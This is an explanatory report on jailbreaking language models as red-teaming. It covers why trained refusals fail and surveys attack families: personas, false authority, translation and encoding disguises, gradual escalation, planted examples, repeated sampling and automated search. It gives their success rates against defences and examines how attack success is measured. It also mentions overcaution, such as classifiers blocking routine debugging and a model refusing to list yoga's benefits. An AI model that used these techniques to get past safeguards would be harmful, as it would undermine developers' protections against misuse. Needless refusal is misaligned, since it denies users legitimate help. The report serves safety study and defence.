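# Jailbreaking as Red-Teaming: What Jailbreak Studies Show About Language Model Safeguards and How Findings Become Defences

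## What is a jailbreak, and what is it for in red-teaming?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model so that it complies with a request its safeguards should have blocked. Language models are the systems that produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers want them to decline some requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent or writing ransomware. Some people look for jailbreaks because they want the forbidden help. Others may use the same prompts for red-teaming, which means attacking a system in its owner's interest to find its weaknesses before real attackers use them.

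### How a model comes to refuse

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes the usual training sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast amount of internet text of uneven quality. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of good answers. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. When the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse. A model that has had this further training is called an "aligned model".

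The training changes what the model tends to do but does not reliably erase what the base model absorbed. NIST warns that attackers can target the training to recover harmful capabilities. The training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, reports scores from 0 to 1 for biology prompts. On the most severe prompts, the safety score rose from 0.943 for the previous model to 0.998, while on harmless prompts the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

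Because trained refusals sometimes fail, developers add other safeguards around the model. A safeguard is any layer that prevents misuse, including refusal training. One kind is the classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company tuned the classifiers meant to stop its Claude Fable 5 model from being used in cyberattacks. These classifiers let a request through only if it looks clearly safe, so they also block some requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin produces false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, and some of these come from programmers doing routine debugging.

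NIST notes that a classifier may also fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, in which case the classifier adds little protection. OpenAI says it trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

Account monitoring covers more than a single message. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes offline abuse detection and a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. The reasoning, at least for biological and chemical weapons, is that one bad answer is rarely enough. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help across many steps, and each further step is another chance to block the request or ban the account.

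Developers can also limit who gets a capability. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

All these outside layers depend on the developer running the service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers and monitoring. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports much less progress in defending models when attackers can manipulate the parameters directly.

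What a jailbreak result shows therefore depends on which safeguard layers were active in the test. OpenAI's published jailbreak results for Astra come from the main model without the classifiers that accompany it in production, and the company says they measure only one layer. A successful jailbreak in such a test is evidence of a weakness in refusal training, but weaker evidence of what a customer could extract from the product.

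### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that an aligned model M would normally refuse, applies some transformation T, and submits T(P) instead. The model returns M(T(P)), and a judge decides, yes or no, whether that response fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the response with P rather than T(P) because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that the intent no longer shows.

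This definition covers prompting only. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also includes changes to a model's weights. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. The narrower definition is more useful for judging safeguards on a hosted service, where customers mostly have only prompts to work with.

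Prompt injection is often called jailbreaking, but it is a different problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a jailbreak, in which the user works against the model's designer, from a prompt injection, in which a bad actor works against the user. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page where the page's author has planted instructions to forward the user's emails. If the assistant obeys, the user is harmed despite having asked for nothing improper. NIST traces the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through a single channel, so text that the model should only read can steer it.

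Usage is not settled. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and he had earlier faulted NIST's previous edition for the same thing|

OpenAI's system card still uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override a developer's instructions, and "indirect" for instructions hidden in third-party content. Nasr and colleagues use "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind.

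Ordinary errors are also different from jailbreaks. A model can give a wrong drug dose without anyone having jailbroken it. When a classifier misses a dangerous request made in plain words, a safeguard has failed, but no one has tricked it. Davies similarly distinguishes a model that says something toxic once from a technique that repeatedly yields accurate harmful information.

Two measures follow from this interest in repeatable techniques:

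- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of harmful requests in a test set that an attack gets answered, under a stated scoring rule and number of tries. If an attack gets 30 of 100 requests answered, its ASR is 30%.
- **A universal jailbreak** is one technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons.

The threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal" varies between studies. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In a test that Anthropic reported in February 2025, a single jailbreak had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none of the 183 active participants managed it. Willison was disappointed by that rule, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have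 exposed a worrying gap. Anthropic argues that universal jailbreaks matter most because an attacker can do less with a narrow one. Both points can be true, but a model with no known universal jailbreak may still have many partial ones.

### Misuse or red-teaming

Whether an attack counts as red-teaming depends on who is attacking, with what permission, and what they do with the result, not on the prompt itself. A criminal uses or sells a jailbreak, while a red-teamer records it and gets it to someone who can repair the safeguard. Some independent researchers fall between the two, because they attack a released model uninvited but want to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

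A jailbreak finding can lead to both government restrictions and better safeguards. In a June 2026 case, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The seriousness of the finding remained in dispute. Anthropic maintained that it was minor, since every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

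Jailbreaking is older than these formal channels. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, users found ways around its restrictions, which people came to call jailbreaking. According to a press account that Willison was quoting by March 2023, OpenAI had responded by having one chatbot attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* described an automatic way to generate an effectively unlimited number of attacks against both open and closed models.

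Systematic research grew quickly from there. The survey by Xu and colleagues catalogues 34 attack methods, nine from 2023, 17 from 2024 and eight from 2025. They find considerably fewer studies of defences, partly because an attacker needs only one path that works. The underlying problem was older. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had spent the previous decade studying inputs that fool other machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers, and that simple attacks had broken one published defence after another.

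### What the attacker has to work with

Attacks also differ in how much of the model the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

1. **The parameters.** The attacker has the whole model and can calculate how a change in the prompt would alter the output. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model.
2. **The output probabilities.** The attacker sees only what goes in and comes out, but the service also returns the scores that the model gave to possible next words. These can reveal that a refusal was a close call.
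3. **The text alone.** The attacker sees an answer or a refusal, as an ordinary chatbot user does.

A provider can restrict some of this access. NIST lists withholding probabilities and capping the number of queries among the defences, but notes that both may interfere with legitimate uses. Limiting attackers to text-only access does not guarantee safety, however. Most of the methods in the survey by Xu and colleagues need only ordinary access to the target, and Nasr and colleagues observe that skilled people routinely succeed by trial and error where automated attacks fail. An attacker can also develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one, so the access that matters may be to a different model.

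Studies also treat the attacker's budget differently. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker ample computing power to test whether a defence can withstand a determined attack at all. FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A safeguard could do badly on the first test and still be expensive enough to break that it would deter most criminals.

### Who does the testing

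Closed testing is the work of the developer's own staff, who keep the results inside the company: OpenAI, for example, spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 models. In invited testing, the developer lets in selected outsiders, as OpenAI did when Davies's team at the AI Security Institute attacked ChatGPT Agent and helped to fix what it found. Open testing is open to anyone, through a public demonstration, a competition or independent research on a released model, and Nasr and colleagues ran one such competition online with over 500 participants. Developers often combine these arrangements. The GPT-5.6 models also went to external testers, and Anthropic now takes reports of possible Fable 5 jailbreaks through a programme on HackerOne|

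, a platform for reporting security flaws.

People often draw broad conclusions from all this testing. Some say that current models are robust, and others say that they are not. Davies remarks that social media posts make models look easy to break while some company papers make it look very hard, and the posts and papers may well be describing different layers, domains and attackers. Another common claim is that attacks transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model also succeeds on others. If so, attackers could use any weak model to develop attacks on strong ones. People also say that jailbreak findings improve defences, which could mean only that the developer blocked the reported technique, or that the next, different attack became harder too.

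The most contested claim is that open testing strengthens defences more than closed testing does. Open testing draws ideas from more people, but it also makes a working attack more likely to reach someone who will misuse it. The two are hard to compare fairly because companies mostly keep the results of their closed tests private.

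## Why do trained refusals fail, and what kinds of attack exploit this?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why trained refusals fail. Some come from observing how models behave under attack, and others from examining the models' internals. These explanations overlap considerably, and none accounts for every attack.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that later work still starts from. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The model then can't meet every aim, and sometimes it complies with the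 harmful request.

To test this, they gave GPT-4 a set of 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. The model answered 3% of them when asked plainly. It answered 22% when the prompt told it to start with an eager opening, but only 6% when told to start with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when the prompt banned the usual language of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. With so few requests, the difference between 22% and 6% is seven answers versus two, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

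The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns skills that its safety training does not cover. Wei and colleagues showed this with encoded harmful requests. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, while the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoding.

They argued that scaling up would not solve either problem. A larger model has more skills for safety training to cover, and the conflict between objectives comes from the training itself, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its base version. They also argued that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker filter cannot flag messages that only the model can interpret.

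Training a model to resist one kind of attack did little to stop the others. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. The model even refused a harmless request when it was put in the same kind of role-play prompt. Yet for each of the study's 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly, because they could not see how either company trained its models. The account is also loose enough to fit almost any attack after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which tries to refine the two causes, still says that the specific reasons for failure are not understood well enough.

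### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, tokens being the words or word fragments it produces one at a time.

Researchers compared aligned versions of two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their base models. When given 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama 2 began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. The base model did not usually begin this way, and it gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When the researchers started the base model's answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell to as little as 2%. A base model can already continue a refusal, so training only has to teach it to start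 one.

The reverse also held. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama 2 completed it harmfully 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens 57% of the time. The reason is easy to see from the probabilities. Let *x* be a harmful request and *h* a harmful answer whose first token is *h₁*. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h₁* | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h₁*).

Training can push the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, which leaves the second nearly unchanged for an attacker who gets past the first token.

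Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages models to refuse at the start of an answer without learning to stop partway through a harmful one. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so it rarely receives a penalty for continuing one.

The researchers tested this explanation by training Llama 2 further on 256 constructed examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When attackers supplied the first five tokens of the answer, their success rate fell from 42% to 3%, with little loss of the model's general usefulness. The success rate of attacks that varied the model's sampling settings fell from 55% to 11%. But the success rate of an automated search attack fell only from 37% to 18%, which suggests that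 shallow refusal is only part of the weakness it exploits.

Later models have the same problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as a harmful answer goes on. These signs appear mainly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a defence can insert that marker partway through an answer and check for them there.

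The explanations can be hard to tell apart. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that making a model answer with a single letter suppresses refusal. Shallow refusal could explain this, because one letter leaves no room for the words that usually open a refusal. Competing objectives could explain it just as well, because the instruction to use one letter also conflicts with refusing.

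### One direction inside the model, or several

Other researchers looked for refusal in the model's internal activity. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A "direction" is a particular pattern of change across that list.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's internal activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference. They did this for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the resulting direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps to cause refusal. Erasing or adding it requires access to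 the model's parameters, but the researchers also found early evidence that some prompt attacks suppress the same direction.

More than one mechanism can produce a refusal, which complicates the single-direction account. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found cones of directions, in which any mixture of a set of basic directions with non-negative weights controls refusal. They also found directions that were unaffected by interventions on each other. This is a stricter test than being at right angles, because a model's later layers can mix directions that start out separate.

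*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks some ability. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The different kinds apparently share a core, so part of the original claim still holds.

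Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but answered anyway. Defenders may therefore be able to use the activations to detect harmful requests even when refusal fails.

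Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a prompt would succeed. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. But when the researchers left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probe on it, accuracy typically averaged under 70% and often fell below chance.

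When Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour, probes that could capture non-linear patterns, which no single direction can express, had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. This result and the earlier one can both be true, because erasing one direction may be enough to stop refusal even if different jailbreaks defeat it by different routes. Xu and colleagues saw successful jailbreaks cluster together in a model's internal activity, clearly apart from harmless prompts, and took this as a promising basis for detection. The left-out tests are a reason for caution, since a detector built on known routes may miss a new one.

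### How far the evidence on attack families goes

Two comparisons supply most of the numbers on particular kinds of attack. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, then repeated them against eight defences. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models and tried five defences on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

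The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the rates are useful mainly for showing which weakness an attack relies on. The two studies' rates are also not comparable, because *JailbreakRadar* includes questions on topics such as political activity and impersonation, which many models will discuss if asked. The models answered 42% of its questions without any attack.

### Personas, fiction and false authority

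A persona attack asks the model to play a character who would not refuse. It exploits competing objectives, because the instruction to stay in character conflicts with the model's training to refuse. The attacker needs only a chat window and can copy the prompt from the internet.

Chu and colleagues tested the three most popular prompts of this kind from a sharing site and measured average attack success rates of 62%, 43% and 43%. Plain questions succeeded 42% of the time, so only the first prompt added much. On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each prompt had a success rate of 2% or less, compared with 39% for plain questions, probably because those models had learned to reject the familiar wording. A classifier that recognises known jailbreak text is usually enough to stop such prompts.

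A freshly written scenario is harder to recognise. The most successful attack Xu and colleagues tested, with an average success rate of 67%, hides the harmful request inside an ordinary-looking task, so that completing the task means producing the forbidden content. Another language model rewrites the request in under a minute, but different versions of the same request often got different results. A classifier applied to the target model's internal activity cut the attack's success rate by over 99% on both Llama 3 and Mistral. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut it by 79% on Llama 3 but only 37% on Mistral.

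In a false-authority attack, the attacker claims a credential or a legitimate purpose. Some requests are reasonable from a doctor or a security engineer but worrying from a stranger, and a model can't check who is typing. The closest attack that Xu and colleagues compared relies on persuasion and averaged 49%. The safety reminder reduced it by 94% on Llama 3 but by only 1% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues suspect that a reminder can only reinforce refusal training that is already fairly good.

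The more dependable remedy for false authority is outside the conversation, in access limits like those on Mythos 5.

### Disguise by encoding, translation or another medium

Disguise attacks exploit mismatched generalisation by putting a request into a form that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover. They take text access and very little work, but the model must be capable enough to understand the disguised request. Chu and colleagues found that translating questions into a language with little training data gave an attack success rate of 76% on GPT-4 and 8% on Llama 2.

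Safeguards have the same difficulty as refusal training. In the same study, a filter for improbable-looking text cut the translation attack's average success rate across models from 30% to 4%, but had no effect on an encoded version. A more recent classifier cut the encoded version's rate from 16% to 3%, but the translated version's only from 30% to 24%. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the internal-activity classifier stopped most attacks almost completely, but reduced the success of a translation attack by only 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama 3. A defence against disguised requests must be able to decode any disguise the model can, or convert the request to plain language before classifying it.

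Disguise can also defeat safeguards that depend on particular words. Chu and colleagues found that, on the most severe topics, such as terrorism, translating the request worked better against Llama 3.1 than the strongest overall attack. They suggest that the model's safeguards respond to specific English phrases, which translation removes.

Attackers can put a request in more forms when a model accepts images and other media. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) explains attacks on these models by the same two causes. For example, a refusal learned on text may not carry over to a picture with the same meaning.

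### Gradual escalation and planted examples

An attacker can also begin with harmless questions and move towards the forbidden one over several turns. Xu and colleagues argue that this works because safety training data consists mostly of short, single exchanges. By the later turns, the conversation no longer resembles anything the model learned to refuse. Each message may look acceptable by itself, which also makes classifiers that read messages one at a time less effective.

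The attacker needs only ordinary access but has to be patient or automate the conversation. An automated version used about 82,000 tokens per goal, compared with under 2,500 for the simplest attacks. Its average attack success rate was 61%, and the rate was fairly similar across the ten models. All five defences reduced its success by less than two thirds on both models. The natural countermeasures are classifiers that read the whole conversation and account monitoring that follows a user across conversations, but neither was among the five defences.

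In a planted-example attack, the attacker writes a single long prompt containing many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, then adds the real request. This exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples without further training. Developers can hardly remove this ability, because users depend on it for ordinary work. The attack requires text access, room for a long prompt and a supply of examples.

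Kirch and colleagues include the technique among their 35 methods, but neither of the two large comparisons tests it, so there is less evidence about how well it works against defences. In 2023 Wei and colleagues tried a version with only a few examples. GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. Defenders can also use the same weakness, and *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists a defence that puts examples of safe behaviour in the prompt. Other obvious options are limits on prompt length and classifiers that read the whole prompt.

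### Repeated sampling and automated search

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same harmful request may get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Repeated sampling can exploit this without changing the request. Qi and colleagues regard this as a consequence of shallow refusal, because if a refusal depends only on the opening words of the response, enough attempts will eventually produce a different opening.

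Chu and colleagues asked each original question under 50 different sampling settings and counted a success if any answer complied. The attack success rate (ASR) was 68% on five open models. Having 50 chances per question inflates this figure relative to the single-answer rates for other attacks, and the rise in success with repeated tries is a separate measurement problem. The attacker needs many queries and preferably control over the settings. A provider can fix the settings, limit queries and watch for accounts that keep repeating a refused request. Deeper refusal training also helps.

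Some attacks replace human trial and error with automated search. An attacker with the model's parameters can calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. This search requires computing power and some expertise. The most demanding search that Xu and colleagues measured used about 444,000 tokens and took 11 minutes per goal on a small model. The resulting text often looks like gibberish, which makes it easier to detect. In tests by Chu and colleagues, a filter for improbable text cut the success rate of the best-known attack of this type from 57% to 9%.

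An attacker without access to the target model's parameters can use a second language model to rewrite the request in response to the target's refusals. One such attack took about 74,000 tokens and two minutes per goal. The method does not depend on a single weakness, because the rewritten request may use a persona, a pretext or a disguise. The prompts read like normal language and differ from one another, so filters for gibberish or known wording do little against them, and defences have to judge the meaning of the request or the answer.

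### Two ways of sorting the attacks

Chu and colleagues sort attacks into six categories by how the attacker produces the prompt. Xu and colleagues sort them into seven by what they consider each attack's main mechanism. The two schemes often group the same attacks differently.

| Kind of attack | Chu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Personas copied from the internet | Human-based | Strategy-based |
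| Persuasion and false authority | Not tested | Strategy-based |
| Encoding and translation | Obfuscation-based | Flaw-based |
| Gradual escalation | Not tested | Multi-round |
| Many planted examples | Not tested | Not covered |
| Repeated sampling | Generation-parameter-based | Shuffle-based, if the text also changes |
| Automated search from human-written prompts | Heuristic-based | Template-based or logprob-based |
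| Search using the model's parameters, without such prompts | Feedback-based | Logprob-based |
| Rewriting by another language model | Feedback-based | LLM-based |
| A model trained to write jailbreaks | Fine-tuning-based | No separate category |

"Logprob" refers to output probabilities, although Xu and colleagues also include other internal signals in the category. Chu and colleagues classify the strongest attack in *JailbreakRadar*, which has an average attack success rate of 87%, as heuristic-based because it starts from a human-written prompt, while Xu and colleagues classify it as logprob-based because of the signal that guides it.

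A provider can use the classification based on signals to identify attacks it could hinder by withholding output probabilities. The classification based on how attackers write prompts better predicts which attacks a filter will catch. Neither groups attacks by the causes Wei and colleagues proposed, and a single category can contain attacks on quite different weaknesses. It is therefore risky to conclude from one blocked attack that the rest of its category will be blocked too.

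### Why some successful attacks are easy to block

The main finding of *JailbreakRadar* is that a high success rate is a poor guide to how an attack will do against a filter. The attacks that are easy to block include simple ones written by people, such as copied personas, but also the heuristic-based attacks that Chu and colleagues single out, which are automated searches that start from human-written prompts and can be quite sophisticated. Both kinds are weak against filters because their prompts all resemble a small number of originals.

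Prompt Guard, a lightweight classifier for jailbreak text, cut the strongest attack's success rate from 87% to zero. It also blocked all three attacks that used copied personas. Against one of the attacks in which a language model rewrites the request, it lowered the success rate only from 65% to 59%.

With all eight defences active, the success rate of every attack that started from a human-written prompt fell to about zero. The two rewriting attacks still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time. The most successful attack, at 36%, disguised requests by replacing sensitive words with harmless-looking ones. Its prompts look much like ordinary requests because it needs no computer-generated gibberish or well-known template.

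The result is less reassuring than it sounds because it leaves out false positives. Chu and colleagues measured how often attacks got past the defences and how often they succeeded, but eight filters in a row may also block many harmless requests, and a provider would need to know how many. Most of the attacks were also designed without these defences in mind, so a filter that recognises today's prompts may do worse once attackers adjust to it.

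They advise researchers to give lower priority to new variations on known prompts. This seems right for finding new weaknesses. The old prompts still matter to providers, because attackers can reuse them without effort and Prompt Guard shows that providers can stop them with few resources.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Some newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which could in principle help with several of the weaknesses above. A model could decode a disguised request, work out what a fictional task would really produce, and check the request against the rules before writing the first word of its answer. Some developers train models to do this, an approach called deliberative alignment.

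The comparison by Xu and colleagues gave encouraging but uneven results. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models, at 17%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 59%. The largest drop was for an automated search attack, which succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and never on o1-mini. Attacks that disguise the request also succeeded less often on o1-mini. The success rate fell from 69% to 2% for a translation attack and from 10% to under 1% for an encoding attack.

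Hiding the request inside an ordinary task still worked on o1-mini 69% of the time, and gradual escalation worked 53% of the time. Both attacks spread the harmful purpose across a task or conversation that looks reasonable at each step. Reasoning about the current message may not be enough to stop them unless it also covers where the whole exchange is heading.

Xu and colleagues suggest that results improved partly because of deliberative alignment, more external red-teaming and several layers of safety training. They did not test these causes separately, so it is still a hypothesis that deliberative alignment helped. They also checked whether newer models looked safer only because they had seen the test questions in training, and concluded that this could not explain the whole improvement.

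The other models weaken the case that reasoning protects a model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, averaged 23%. (The paper's text gives about 17%, level with o1-mini, but its results for the individual attacks average 23%.) Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not known as a reasoning model, did about as well, at 24%. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has an optional reasoning mode, averaged 62%, slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The ability to reason evidently does not protect a model by itself, and how the developer trains the model to use that ability probably matters more.

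More capable models can also be more vulnerable to an old attack. The encoding attack that worked 10% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked 43% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% on Qwen3-235B. This is the pattern Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023, in which a model's skills grow faster than the safety training that should cover them, though o1-mini is evidence that a developer can prevent it. The figures do not separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability. A fair test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, but none of their ten models is newer than 2025, so their results are a weak guide to the reasoning models people use now.

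## How is attack success measured?

Two studies can report attack success rates (ASRs) of 20% and 90% for the same attack without either being wrong. The rate depends on which requests researchers test, how they judge the answers, how many tries they allow, how they set up the attack and which safeguards they leave on. An attack usually counts as successful on a request if a judge scores the answer above some threshold in at least one try. The judge is usually another language model, because people are too slow and expensive to read thousands of answers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often call one system safer, or one attack stronger, by comparing rates that measure different things or measure them badly.

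### The requests

In 2023 researchers mostly used AdvBench, a list of harmful requests with so many near-duplicates that some researchers now use only 50 of the requests. Three projects from 2024 then became standard. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests and a classifier for judging the answers. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories. StrongREJECT is best known for a scoring rule meant to stop empty or useless answers from counting as jailbreaks.

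Two studies that use the same benchmark may test different requests. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used 200 HarmBench requests, while other 2026 studies used 159 or 100. The selection matters because some topics are easier to attack than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. A list can also include requests that models answer without any attack, which was the case for 42% of the questions in *JailbreakRadar*.

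Researchers still used all three standards in 2026, but many now correct or add to them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers a selection of HarmBench requests on which judges are more consistent. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, some of them taken from earlier datasets. Outside experts reviewed the more technical half, partly to remove requests that someone could easily pass off as harmless.

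### The judge

The choice of judge can affect the measured attack success rate (ASR) more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 AdvBench requests per model, and scored the results with three judges. An attack that translates requests into languages with little training data had an ASR of 96.0% with the first judge, 62.7% with the second and 2.7% with the third. It ranked first among the eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third.

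The judge that gave 96.0% only checks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success. The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The judge that gave 62.7% is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers.

The judge that gave 2.7% is a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

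(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) ÷ 8,

which runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. An answer rated 3 for both qualities scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but one more point for either would make it a success. If a study has many middling answers, a small change in the threshold can therefore change its ASR considerably.

Readers cannot correct for the choice of judge by assuming that one is always stricter. An attack that wrapped the request in layers of fiction scored 0% with the trained classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT instructions, the reverse of the pattern for translation. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which judge was right, and they ran the full experiment only once.

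*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. Four widely used judges did little better than chance on average, although earlier checks had found that such judges agreed closely with people. Those checks used ordinary answers, whereas attacks often produce strange or garbled text. The result probably exaggerates how bad judges are in everyday use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

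Judge errors also add up when an attack makes many tries. If a judge mislabels each harmless answer as a success with 1% probability, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success after 100 harmless answers to a request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack based on mass sampling benefited especially from such errors.

Some teams now check their judges and publish the error rates. Timm and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it passes tests for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content. Their judge's verdicts matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so its success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

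### The number of tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *k* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

Suppose that each try at jailbreaking a model has a 2% chance of success on every request in a test set. One try per request gives an average ASR of 2%, while 100 tries give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. For a second model, the chance is 4% on half of the requests and zero on the rest. One try per request still gives an average of 2%, but 100 tries give an ASR of only about 49%, because they succeed on about 98% of the vulnerable half and none of the others. The two models have the same single-try ASR, although a persistent attacker would succeed on far more requests with the first.

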